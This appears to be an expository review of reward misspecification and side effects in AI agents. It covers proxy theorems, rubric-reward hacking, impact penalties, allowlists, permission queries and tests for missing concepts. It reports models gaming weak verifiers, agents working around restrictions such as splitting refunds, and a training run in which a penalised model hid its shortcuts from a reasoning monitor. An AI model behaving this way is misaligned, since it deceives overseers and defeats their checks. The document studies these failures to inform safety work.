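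High entropy doesn't guarantee low coverage, even if the premise is true. Zhang states that if H is at least log₂(n + 1), then Cₙ is at most n/(n + 1). For one formula, an entropy of 1 bit or more would therefore limit coverage to 50%. But suppose one pattern accounts for 60% of attacks and 16 others for 2.5% each. The entropy is about 2.6 bits, yet a formula for the first pattern catches 60% of attacks.

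The entropy measurements have problems too. Zhang took the patterns only from attacks that the monitor had missed, so they don't describe attacks in general. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seven largest groups contain 40% of the missed attacks, but Zhang reports that the eight most common patterns cover only 27%. The reported entropy of 2.81 bits is the value for seven equal groups, and it leaves out the 60% of missed attacks that belonged to no group. Counting each of those as its own pattern gives about 5.9 bits.

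Zhang also derived new formulas from the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, but the share of attacks caught did not rise. Zhang takes this as confirmation of the bound, but the original monitor caught only 6% and the reported bound allows 27%, so formulas aimed at the most common patterns should have been able to catch more. The way the formulas were made is a more likely cause of the failure. A program that copies sequences of calls from past attacks produces narrow rules. If the next attack uses different calls to reach the same outcome, a rule about that outcome has a better chance of catching it.

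## What happens to unlabelled things when an agent optimises

Training gives an agent no reason to prefer a harmless run to a harmful one that gets the same labels. But harm often makes better labels easier to get, and training then favours it. The more thoroughly the agent optimises, the more harm there may be.

### Indifference, trade-offs and avoidance

The robot that scatters the papers is *indifferent* to them and would take the same route if the floor were empty. A small incentive can change its route. In the office with the ramp, a penalty of 0.16 for scattering papers would make the seven-move route around them better than the five-move route through them.

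In a *trade-off*, the agent gains reward by using up something that nobody listed. Suppose a company rewards its refund agent for every case it closes, and the agent can close a case by passing it to a human colleague. If the reward doesn't account for the colleague's time, the agent gets more reward by using more of it. A small penalty for passing cases on may change little, since the agent will still pass on every case whose reward exceeds the penalty.

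In *deliberate avoidance*, the agent knows a rule and chooses an action because the rule doesn't cover it. An agent that knew about the $42 limit on each refund might split a $50 refund in two. Somebody could add a rule about totals, but the agent might look for a way around that too.

Deliberate avoidance is hard to establish from behaviour alone. A shield can redirect a robot that has no concept of a shield, so a change of route after somebody adds a rule is weak evidence of deliberate avoidance. The evidence is stronger if the agent changes its behaviour as soon as it reads about the rule, before the rule has blocked or penalised it. In 2026, AI companies reported several cases in which agents worked around restrictions instead of stopping. But an agent can do a lot of damage to unlisted things without knowing about any rule.

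### The theorems on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied trade-offs in a mathematical model with five premises:

1. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. People's utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute.
2. Resources are limited. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and increases with every attribute. Giving up some of one attribute therefore makes room for more of any other.
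3. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
4. The robot's objective, called the *proxy*, depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each of those.
5. The robot changes the world gradually, through feasible states, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the robot could not have finished optimizing.

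For example, suppose people have nine units to divide among three goods, in amounts a, b and c. The true value is √a + √b + √c, and the proxy is √a + √b. The table shows what happens as a robot raises a and b together.

| a and b, each | c | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
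| 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

If the robot starts from equal shares, the proxy rises from 3.46 to 4.24 while the true value falls from 5.20 to 4.24. If it starts with a and b at 1, the true value rises at first, and anyone who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy was working. The theorem doesn't imply that optimization always does harm overall. If the robot starts from the first row, the true value ends where it began, and if c starts above 8, people end up better off.

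The loss from equal shares is only 18%, because c can't fall below zero and people can live without it. The second theorem covers worse cases. It requires that for every number u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. This tends to be true when people value each extra unit of an attribute less the more of it they have.

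Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy can push utility below any level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that if the condition fails, a robot can optimize at least one incomplete proxy without this happening.

The size of the loss depends heavily on how low c can go. With −e^(−x) in place of each √x in the example, equal shares have a true value of −0.15. The robot's outcome has a true value of −1.02 if c can't go below 0, −148 if c can fall to −5, and about −22,000 if c can fall to −10.

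### How realistic are the premises?

The conclusion depends largely on the premise about resources, which puts every attribute in competition with every other. A painting on the office wall doesn't compete with coffee deliveries, so a robot that optimizes deliveries has no reason to damage it. The papers compete with the deliveries only because they lie on the shortest route.

Diminishing returns matter too. If the true value were a + b + c, the robot could convert all of c into a and b without changing the total of 9.

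The premise that the proxy keeps increasing often fails for a list of predicates, because the proxy can't increase once every predicate is true. Suppose the reward depended only on whether a and b were each at least 3. Equal shares would earn the full reward, and so would the last row of the table. The robot would have no reason either to use up c or to spare it. In practice, designers often add something that can always improve, such as a discount for slow deliveries, and this restores the pressure to use up c.

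Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies in the model. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, which is the idea behind impact penalties. A suitable proxy then rises only when the true value does. The second is for people to update the proxy as the world changes. At any moment, they should list the attributes that add the most value per unit of resources. In the table, these are a and b until the shares are equal, after which somebody has to stop the robot or change the list.

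The guarantee for this second remedy covers only small steps by a robot that doesn't waste resources. A wasteful robot could destroy a lot of c for a tiny gain in a. Without a limit on waste, switching the robot off immediately gives the best guarantee.

### A complete list with the wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) tests whether listing everything people care about would solve the problem, following an objection by Neth that the earlier model considers only proxies with missing attributes. The paper's proxies increase with every attribute that people care about, but may weigh the attributes differently than people do.

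Their theorem concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the states from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. If the feasible states are bounded, then for any point on the frontier, some complete proxy leads to an outcome no better than that point. In the example with nine units, the proxy 10a + b + c includes all three goods, but a robot that optimizes it puts everything into a. The true value falls to 3.00, below the 4.24 that results from leaving c out of the proxy.

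Cross and colleagues also show that testing whether an agent's values agree with people's can be of little help. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches, which gives four possible outcomes. It values three of them exactly as people do, but ranks the fourth, a train crash, above all the others. An agent that optimizes these values will cause the crash.

As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, these results prove that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Older experiments give some idea of how often imperfect proxies do damage. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. For five of the proxies, larger neural networks earned a lower true reward.

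Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights was among those five harmful proxies, although longer training on another also lowered the true reward. The other four harmful proxies replaced, omitted or only partly measured something that mattered. In the COVID simulation, for example, the proxy covered health and the economy but not political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before people could see signs of infection. This kept both illness and average restrictions low, but the political cost was high.

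In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew, so tests on a smaller agent would have given little warning. Nine proxies are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that leaving something out of a proxy is riskier in practice than giving it slightly the wrong weight.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers of language models now use long lists of predicates as rewards. A *rubric* lists yes-or-no criteria for a good answer to one particular question, and a language model called the *verifier* decides which criteria the answer meets. If criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 when the verifier judges that it holds and 0 otherwise, the reward is

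R = [Σ_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + Σ_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1 − g_k)] / Σ_k |w_k|.

Negative weights are for things an answer should avoid. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric gives 10 points for explaining when to seek urgent care, 5 for mentioning fluids and 5 for describing how to take a temperature. An answer that covers only fluids and how to take a temperature scores 10/20 = 0.5, the same as one that covers only when to seek urgent care.

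Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the damage caused by a bad verifier from that caused by an incomplete rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as a weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three much stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but was not used in training.

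Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Subject | Verifier | Agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
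| Medicine | Strong | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak verifier, the model mostly learned to satisfy the verifier without meeting the criteria. The reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Medical training runs with larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter models followed the same pattern. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier improved until the end.

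The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. These are all labelling errors, and a better verifier avoids many of them.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

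The ratings behind this reversal used a seven-point scale. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. In both subjects, overall quality fell about half as much with the strong verifier, which gave better labels, as with the weak one.

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers or headings. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and included more false claims.

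Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble, so the rubric barely covers accuracy or the reader's time. The agent sacrifices some of both to cover more of the listed points, which resembles a trade-off in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They take answers the model wrote with the rubric in its prompt and measure the probability it assigns to them without the rubric. This measure closely tracked the panel's rubric scores and showed when training with the weak verifier had stopped helping. But with the strong verifier, it kept improving to the end of the medical run in which judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model. It measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect problems the rubric leaves out.

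Mahmoud and colleagues used only language models as judges, and these may share blind spots. They trained only one model per configuration. They also did not rebalance the rubrics to test whether the weights caused the decline, so the evidence for that cause is correlational.

Judges without rubrics can also disagree. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with other models. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%, but in science, one judge preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. The medical result looks fairly solid, but judgements of overall quality are not a reliable substitute for the truth in every subject.

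### Making better use of the same criteria

Developers would rather not rewrite thousands of rubrics, so researchers have looked for ways to get better results from the criteria they already have.

One method is *rubric dropout*, which ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reason in *Rubric Dropout* that a shortcut, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, reliably earns reward only if the criterion it satisfies always counts. Within a step, all answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

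The experiments used Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. Both judges also scored the models on separate benchmarks. When no criteria were dropped, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

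Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement. If three criteria are near-copies and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together, though nearly all their comparisons rest on one training run per setting.

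*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the reward formula, which adds up the points for each criterion. A model can therefore make up for missing the one important decision with several easy points, as in the fever example. In one test, naming an extra item in a medical answer without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase might change it.

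The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it holds. Each group also has a *failure clause*, such as one about delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit. The table compares medical models on *coverage*, the score on rubrics like those used in training, and *appropriateness*, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training.

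| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Added criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added criteria, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The model trained on added criteria answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric model answered with 5,300 characters and met both.

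Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so addition causes part of the problem, but probably not all of it. Even with a single group, which leaves nothing to add up, appropriateness stayed 17 points below that of the untrained model. The remaining loss most likely comes from whatever the criteria don't cover, which was Mahmoud and colleagues' original explanation.

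The effect also varies by subject, and an incomplete list doesn't always make things worse. Training on added criteria lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in creative and other writing, for reasons that remain unclear.

Dropout and grouping both weaken the incentive to collect easy points, which can indirectly protect unlisted qualities. But neither can distinguish between two answers that get the same verdict on every criterion. Failure clauses can, because they add new predicates, but someone has to think of those predicates first.

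### A penalty on written reasoning

Rubrics mostly reward the presence of good things. Penalizing a sign of bad behaviour carries another risk, because a model can stop showing the sign while continuing the behaviour.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses an example from the company's own training, a run in which the training signal also covered this reasoning, so that mentioning a shortcut could reduce the model's reward. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

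During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

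The 61% counts words, not shortcuts. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 89 were mentioned, there would be 126 at the end, of which 80 were mentioned and 46 were not. Anyone who tracked only the words would report a large improvement even though the behaviour had got worse.

The model could have learned this apparently deliberate avoidance without knowing about the penalty, because training makes penalised behaviour rarer and the penalty here fell partly on talking about shortcuts. Whatever the cause, the label became less useful. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts could have caught up to 89% of them at the start of training, but only up to 64% at the end. Keeping such penalties away from written reasoning would preserve it as evidence, but some other method would then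 be needed to prevent the shortcuts.

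## Default rules for what has no label

Designers can't list every harm in advance, but they can set a *default rule* for how an agent should treat whatever they left off the list. The rule can block unlisted actions, penalize the agent for changing unlisted things, or require it to ask first.

### Allowlists and blocklists

A *blocklist* names what an agent may not do and permits everything else. An *allowlist* names what the agent may do and refuses everything else. If the list's author forgets an action, a blocklist permits it even if it is harmful, while an allowlist refuses it even if it is harmless. Omissions from an allowlist therefore lead to refused work instead of harm. Refused work is also easier to notice, because somebody is usually waiting for it.

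Several recent guards for language-model agents use defaults of this kind. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), one grants each tool call only the privileges it needs, and another blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

A strict default can block a lot of legitimate work. The AgentSpec recipient lists, for example, stopped one agent from completing most of its harmless Slack runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Some of these agents ran in a *sandbox*, which lets a program use only certain files. Sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and the software then offered to run the commands without protection. People tended to turn the sandbox off after repeated offers, so a strict default can leave them with no protection.

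A permitted action can also have effects that nobody considered. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter checked the text of a command rather than its effect on files. A command that builds a program may look harmless and still run malicious code hidden in a library.

The office robot has the same problem. An allowlist of moves would have to include "right", which usually does no harm but scatters the papers when the robot is at C1. A list of permitted *effects*, such as changes to the robot's own position, would exclude scattering, but only if the software can detect it. An allowlist that uses only the labels can't exclude scattering, because the step that scatters the papers has the same label as an ordinary move.

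### Penalties for changing the world

An *impact penalty* makes changes costly instead of forbidding them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that holding every omitted attribute constant would prevent the losses in their model, but a useful agent has to change something. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore give the agent the reward

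r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all states x in S. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting from s to x. The penalty is then the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states.

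Take the office with the ramp, where a shield keeps the robot to nine safe cells. Suppose the state records the robot's cell and whether the papers are stacked, and the robot can't restack them. While the papers are stacked, the robot can be in any of eight cells, since entering C2 scatters them. Once they are scattered, it can be in any of the nine, which makes 17 states in all. From C1 with the papers stacked, the robot can reach every one of them. If it moves to C2, it loses the eight states with stacked papers, so compared with staying at C1 the penalty is

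d = 8/17 ≈ 0.47.

Moves that leave the papers alone have no penalty, because the robot can always go back. If β is at least 0.33, the longer route along row D is best. Nobody had to write a predicate for the papers or decide what they were worth.

However, the penalty depends on what the state records. If the state recorded only the robot's cell, all nine states would remain reachable and the penalty would be zero. If it also recorded which of three ways the papers fell, depending on the side from which the robot entered C2, the penalty for the same event would be 26/35, or about 0.74.

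Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. Designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could earn under Rᵢ if it took action a now, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. This method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

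R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that begins with the papers stacked, and the discount factor is 0.9. A robot at C1 could do nothing forever and receive 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it moves to C2, it receives 1 for that step and nothing afterwards. The penalty is |1 − 10| = 9, or 0.9 after scaling.

Designers don't have to guess which auxiliary rewards will matter. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five prevented side effects. Their full method got the best outcome in all five of their small grid worlds, one of which tested whether the agent would disable its off switch. An ordinary agent got the best outcome in two. But random rewards can protect a stack of papers only if the state distinguishes stacked papers from scattered ones.

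### What would have happened otherwise?

The choice of baseline can create incentives of its own. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines.

| Baseline | What the agent's effects are compared with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back |
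| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | A car would crash if its driver program did nothing, so spilling coffee in it incurs no penalty |

The first two failures happened in experiments, and the third is hypothetical. The stepwise baseline avoided the first two, but it relies on inaction being safe.

A good baseline also doesn't determine which changes are bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant penalized for each kilogram of waste. This penalty may favor a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of poison.

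Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They replace the Q-values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks. They also adjust the weight after each action:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here α is the acceptable rate of bad outcomes, η is a step size, and ℓₜ is the observed loss, for example 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. If sufficient caution eventually prevents bad outcomes, the long-run average loss is at most α, even in an adversarial environment. In tests on coding tasks and text games, the measured rates were close to the targets.

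This solves much of the problem of choosing a weight, but the guarantee covers only losses that somebody observes. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, an observed harm raises λ by 0.095. An unnoticed harm lowers it by 0.005, just as a harmless action would, so a robot gradually becomes less cautious if it keeps scattering papers and nobody notices.

### Asking before changing anything

Designers can also have the agent ask which changes are acceptable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, consider a robot that has to turn off a switch in a building with carpets, boxes and doors. It proceeds as follows:

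1. Sort the features of the world into *free*, *locked* and *unknown*. The robot knows that it may change its own location and the switch. The carpets, boxes and doors are unknown.
2. Treat unknown features as locked, and look for the best policy that changes only free ones.
3. Find the unknown features worth asking about. If everything unknown were free, the best route would cross a carpet, so the carpet is relevant. If the carpet were locked, the best route would move a box and open a door, so they are relevant too. The robot keeps trying combinations until no new features turn up. One box and one door never do, so it doesn't ask about them.
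4. Choose a question about at most k features, ask it, and plan again with the answer.

The robot chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*. Regret is the extra return the best alternative question would have made possible, and the maximum is the largest regret across all combinations of permissions the person might have in mind.

Suppose the robot in the office doesn't know whether it may break the vase or scatter the papers, and can ask about only one of them. Without permission, it takes row D, for a return of 0.531. Permission to scatter the papers would raise the return to 0.656, and permission to risk the vase would raise it to 0.770.

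| Question | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| May I break the vase? | Only scattering the papers is acceptable | 0.656 − 0.531 = 0.125 |
| May I scatter the papers? | Only breaking the vase is acceptable | 0.770 − 0.531 ≈ 0.24 |

The robot asks about the vase, although almost anyone would say no, because it chooses questions by how useful an answer could be, not by how likely that answer is. An agent with reasonable estimates of the likely answers would ask about the papers instead. But a bad question wastes only the person's time, because anything the robot hasn't asked about stays locked.

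In simulations with ten randomly placed carpets, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. The later *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot starts with no route it knows is safe. The robot then tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In one example, each of two routes requires permission to change two features, one of which is common to both routes. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for a method that starts with the most promising route.

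Users need to answer even well-chosen questions carefully, but Zhong and colleagues report that people who get frequent approval requests often approve everything or turn the requests off. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' complaints, with categories for agents that ask too little and agents that ask too much. Agents may also fail to recognize when to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that none of the small models trained on examples of actions to avoid learned to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous.

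### Does a default replace a good vocabulary?

A default does not necessarily make a good vocabulary unnecessary. The argument that it does is that nobody can list every harm, but a default protects everything people haven't explicitly released, so the list can stay incomplete.

This is partly right. The agent does need a feature for the papers to protect them, but nobody has to decide in advance that the papers matter. An engineer could plausibly record every object a camera recognizes without judging what each is worth.

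But "everything" here covers only what is in the agent's description of the world. If the papers aren't in that description, scattering them changes no locked feature, incurs no impact penalty and prompts no question, so the robot goes through C2 under all three defaults. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that they assume somebody has given the robot features that the human understands. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model leaves out this effect.

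A more detailed description creates the opposite problem. If it includes floor wear and dust, which change slightly with every trip, an agent that treats unknown features as locked can't move until somebody unlocks them. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with impact penalties when small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. A strong penalty stops the agent from doing anything and a weak one may permit harm, so somebody still has to decide which differences count.

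Default rules work best where a complete description of the agent's effects already exists. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back every change to a file until the user accepts it, whichever command made the change. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The system doesn't need a list of harmful changes because it records all changes to files. It can't undo a password leak, though, because that happens outside the file system.

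### Incomplete contracts

People face a similar problem when they hire one another. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts. A complete contract would specify what the parties owe each other in every possible situation. People usually can't write one because they can't foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts. For example, a contract to deliver peas next Tuesday may not mention a hurricane that destroys the crop.

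Incomplete contracts still work because courts and social norms supply the missing terms. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase the contract doesn't mention. If they broke it, they might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

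Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a way to predict whether a community would consider an action wrong and to count that against the action. Such a default could adapt to circumstances better than an impact penalty. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, breaking the vase may be acceptable, unless the patients consider the vase sacred.

They also draw a lesson from economics about work that is only partly measurable. Paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. In the office, the discount factor rewards the robot for speed. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 weakens that incentive and cuts the penalty needed to protect the papers from about 0.16 to 0.02. A rough estimate of the papers' value is then more likely to be enough, although the robot still needs some reason to go around them.

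The comparison fails for sanctions, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield partly acknowledge. Workers have interests of their own, which fines, dismissal and shame can affect. It is hard to see how to impose such penalties on an AI system, so designers would have to build them into its objective. Language models now contain far more information about human norms than the robots of 2018 did, but predicting that people would object doesn't change a reward that depends only on coffee, office and decoration.

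Courts can also consider evidence about things the contract never mentioned. The owner of the papers could show a judge the mess, and the judge could rule that the robot's operator should have prevented it. A monitor with a fixed vocabulary can't accept such evidence, so the owner would have to complain to someone who can change the vocabulary.

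## How to tell that a concept is missing

A complaint from the owner of the scattered papers would show that the robot's vocabulary lacks a predicate, but only after the harm was done. Engineers can also search for such gaps deliberately, but they need an exact definition of a gap to do so.

### Sufficient vocabularies

Let J(τ) be the verdict, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", that people would give on a trajectory τ if they knew everything that happened in it. A vocabulary is *sufficient* if, for all trajectories τ and τ′,

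trace(τ) = trace(τ′) implies J(τ) = J(τ′).

A vocabulary is sufficient if any two trajectories that people judge differently also have different traces. The standard theory of reward machines places the same condition on labels, but with the written reward in place of people's verdicts. A perfect monitor over the labels is possible in principle exactly when the vocabulary is sufficient.

Based on the definition, we can test for a missing concept by looking for two runs with equal traces but different verdicts. The table shows this *equal-trace test* applied to four runs of the office robot.

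| Run | What happened | Trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Took the doorway and scattered the papers | { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office} | Unacceptable |
| 2 | Took the doorway, which was clear | { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office} | Acceptable |
| 3 | Went around the papers | { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, { }, { }, {office} | Acceptable |
| 4 | Broke a vase | { }, {coffee}, { }, {decoration} | Unacceptable |

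Runs 1 and 2 prove that {coffee, office, decoration} is not sufficient. Runs 1 and 3 also have different verdicts, but they don't prove this, because a rule that counts steps could tell them apart. One conflicting pair is enough to prove that a concept is missing, but a concept could still be missing even if every pair checked agrees.

Engineers could group recordings by trace and have people judge a few from each group. The reviewers have to watch the recordings, because the logs within a group are identical. If papers lie in the doorway on half of the short trips, five random recordings of short trips have a 94% chance of including trips both with and without papers. If papers are there on one trip in 100, reviewers need about 300 recordings for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run.

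A conflicting pair can also result from a labelling error, such as a sensor missing a broken vase, or from inconsistent reviewers. Reviewers can check their consistency by judging the same recordings again. Comparing judges with and without a rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, is a looser version of the test, because badly chosen weights can also make the judges disagree.

Long traces rarely repeat exactly, so engineers may have to construct the pairs. In a simulator, they can change something that no predicate describes, replay the same actions, and check whether the verdict changes. Random changes might reveal a problem nobody suspected, but they can only involve objects that somebody put in the simulator.

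Rain gauges can also give the same reading in different situations. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studies gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reports zero rain, which is also the most common correct reading, so on a dry day nobody can tell from the reading whether the gauge is blocked. The usual remedy is to compare the gauge with its neighbours, but Tematelewo found that existing methods worked poorly when a large cluster of gauges was blocked at once, as might happen after a sandstorm. Reviewers who depend on the robot's own camera have the same weakness, because they can't judge anything the camera missed.

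### Why gaps are hard to notice

A system that learns from human feedback may never find a conflict, because it can often explain the feedback with the concepts it already has. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) warns that the system may then adopt a wrong hypothesis instead of detecting that it needs a new concept.

In the office with the ramp, the vocabulary includes the robot's location, and the papers lie at C2. Suppose someone presses a "bad" button whenever the robot scatters the papers. The hypothesis "never enter C2" fits every press. The robot switches to the route along row D, the presses stop, and the training seems to have succeeded.

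Then somebody moves the papers to D2. The robot scatters them there, gets another press and adds "never enter D2". The shield blocks the ramp, so the robot now has no permitted route to the office, even on days when the floor is clear.

A trip through C2 when it was empty would have exposed the mistake, because it would have produced the same trace as the earlier trips through C2 but no one would have complained. The robot never made that trip because its hypothesis ruled it out. A wrong hypothesis can prevent an agent from collecting the evidence against it.

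Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about what it has learned. A robot that assigned a small probability to "something I have no predicate for" would have a reason to ask about C2 before avoiding it permanently. If it were certain of its rule, it would have to treat any later approval of a trip through C2 as the person's mistake.

### Asking what differs between two states

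A system may also detect a missing concept when it tries to explain a decision. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a character has to get past a skull to reach a key. A player supplies a list of concepts and example images for training a classifier for each one.

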